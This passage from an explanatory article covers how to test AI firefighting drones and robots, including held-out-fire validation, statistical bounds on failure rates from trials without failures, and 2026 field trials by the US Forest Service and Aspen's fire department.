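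| Whole fires | Region, vegetation and season | Performance at a similar fire |
| A whole region | Type of disaster and camera | Performance in a new region |
| A whole type of disaster | Camera and list of labels | Performance in an unfamiliar kind of disaster |

With six burns, a team can train six models, each on five burns, and test each model on the burn left out of its training. The individual scores are more useful than their average. Scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.31 average 0.79, which obscures the very poor result on the last burn. If that was the only burn on peat, the agency has a reason to keep the drone away from peat fires until the team has more data on them.

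Engineers have to keep data from the excluded fire out of every choice that affects the result. If they set the alarm threshold using images from that fire, the test no longer measures how the system handles an unfamiliar one. A large pretrained model's training data may also already include published photographs of the fire, which is easier to overlook.

After these tests, the team will usually train the release model on all six burns. That leaves no unseen burn to test it on, so the six scores show how well the training method tends to work and are only indirect evidence about the released model. The next fire is the first direct test, provided the team records the results before training on any images from that fire.

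The hardest of these tests leaves a type of disaster out of the training data. A detector that was trained only on floods and fails on earthquakes may still work well on floods. The test shows what could happen if an agency sent the detector to an earthquake anyway, and whether its monitor would raise an alarm.

### What a run without failures proves

Field trials test the complete robot, including the radio, the fallback and the crew. Suppose its true failure rate is p. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, a run without failures rules out any rate for which that chance is below 5%, so the upper bound is

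p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 trials, this is 4.9%. A handy approximation is 3/n, which gives 5%. **Sixty successes in a row therefore still allow for about one failure in every 20 missions.**

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One failure in 60 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 7.7%. The team would need 93 trials with no more than one failure to bring it below 5%.

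Repeated passes over one fire are not independent trials. If all the passes over a fire succeed or fail together, sixty passes over six fires count as only six trials, and the upper bound is 39%.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those tested. Suppose 15% of future missions involve a new condition, as in the earlier Good–Turing example. The 60 trials don't rule out failure on all of those missions, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.85 × 4.9% + 15%, or about 19%.

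The calculation is harder for a model that learns in the field. If it carries its changes from one mission to the next, each of the 60 trials tested a different version. If it returns to the same starting state each time, the team can treat the learning as part of the system and count each whole mission as one trial, but the results don't cover longer missions, where errors have more time to build up. A fixed model avoids this problem until the next release, when trials of the old version become only indirect evidence about the new one.

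### Field trials in 2026

In June 2026, the US Forest Service and its partners tested robotic ground vehicles in Georgia, on rough terrain designed to resemble wildfire conditions. According to Mother Jones, the vehicles were expected to carry up to 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms) of hose, tools, water and medical supplies over rocky roads and slopes. A Forest Service fire officer said they showed promise, but the technology is not yet ready for routine use on wildfires.

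A course like this can show whether a loaded vehicle climbs a slope or tips over. It is a much weaker test of perception near a fire unless it also includes smoke, heat, ash and falling trees. The published account omits the number of runs and failures, so no one can use it to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

The fire department in Aspen, Colorado, is closer to operational use. It is buying firefighting drones from the company Seneca for about $2.5 million over five years, with money from private donors. Five drones work together, using sensors and AI to estimate distance and wind speed before they release water or retardant. NEPM's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* reports that crews have so far used them only on prescribed burns in California, with help from Seneca's staff. Aspen could begin its own flights as early as 2027.

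The department hopes to reach remote lightning fires before firefighters do. The place, the operators and the kind of fire would all differ from those in California. Under Robin Murphy's definition, a new place or new operators would be enough to make the use "novel", so good results in California would be only partial evidence that the system would work in Colorado. Joe Stutler, a firefighter with nearly 60 years of experience and no connection to the project, told NEPM that he had not seen any results.

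The FAA's waiver limits some of the risk. The drones may fly up to 200 feet (about 60 metres) but not over populated areas, and someone must keep them in sight at all times. For a fire behind a ridge, the department would need an observer on the ridge or beyond it, which removes part of the advantage of sending a drone first. But crews working within these limits have a chance to notice errors while they gain experience.

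Mother Jones also describes a trial in which University of Idaho researchers repeatedly flew a thermal camera over a prescribed grassland fire and trained models to predict how fast it would spread. The short-term predictions worked well during the experiment. However, the work remains a proof of concept, and training and predicting within one fire is similar to testing a model on held-out frames from that fire rather than on a new one.

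Agencies could learn more from future trials by recording every attempt, including those they stop early, and by deliberately varying the smoke, terrain and operators. They could also test the monitor by introducing conditions the model was not trained on, such as a new type of vegetation, with a safety pilot ready to take over. A trial in which the drone detects the unfamiliar conditions and retreats safely is a success for the monitor, even though the drone does not help put out the fire.
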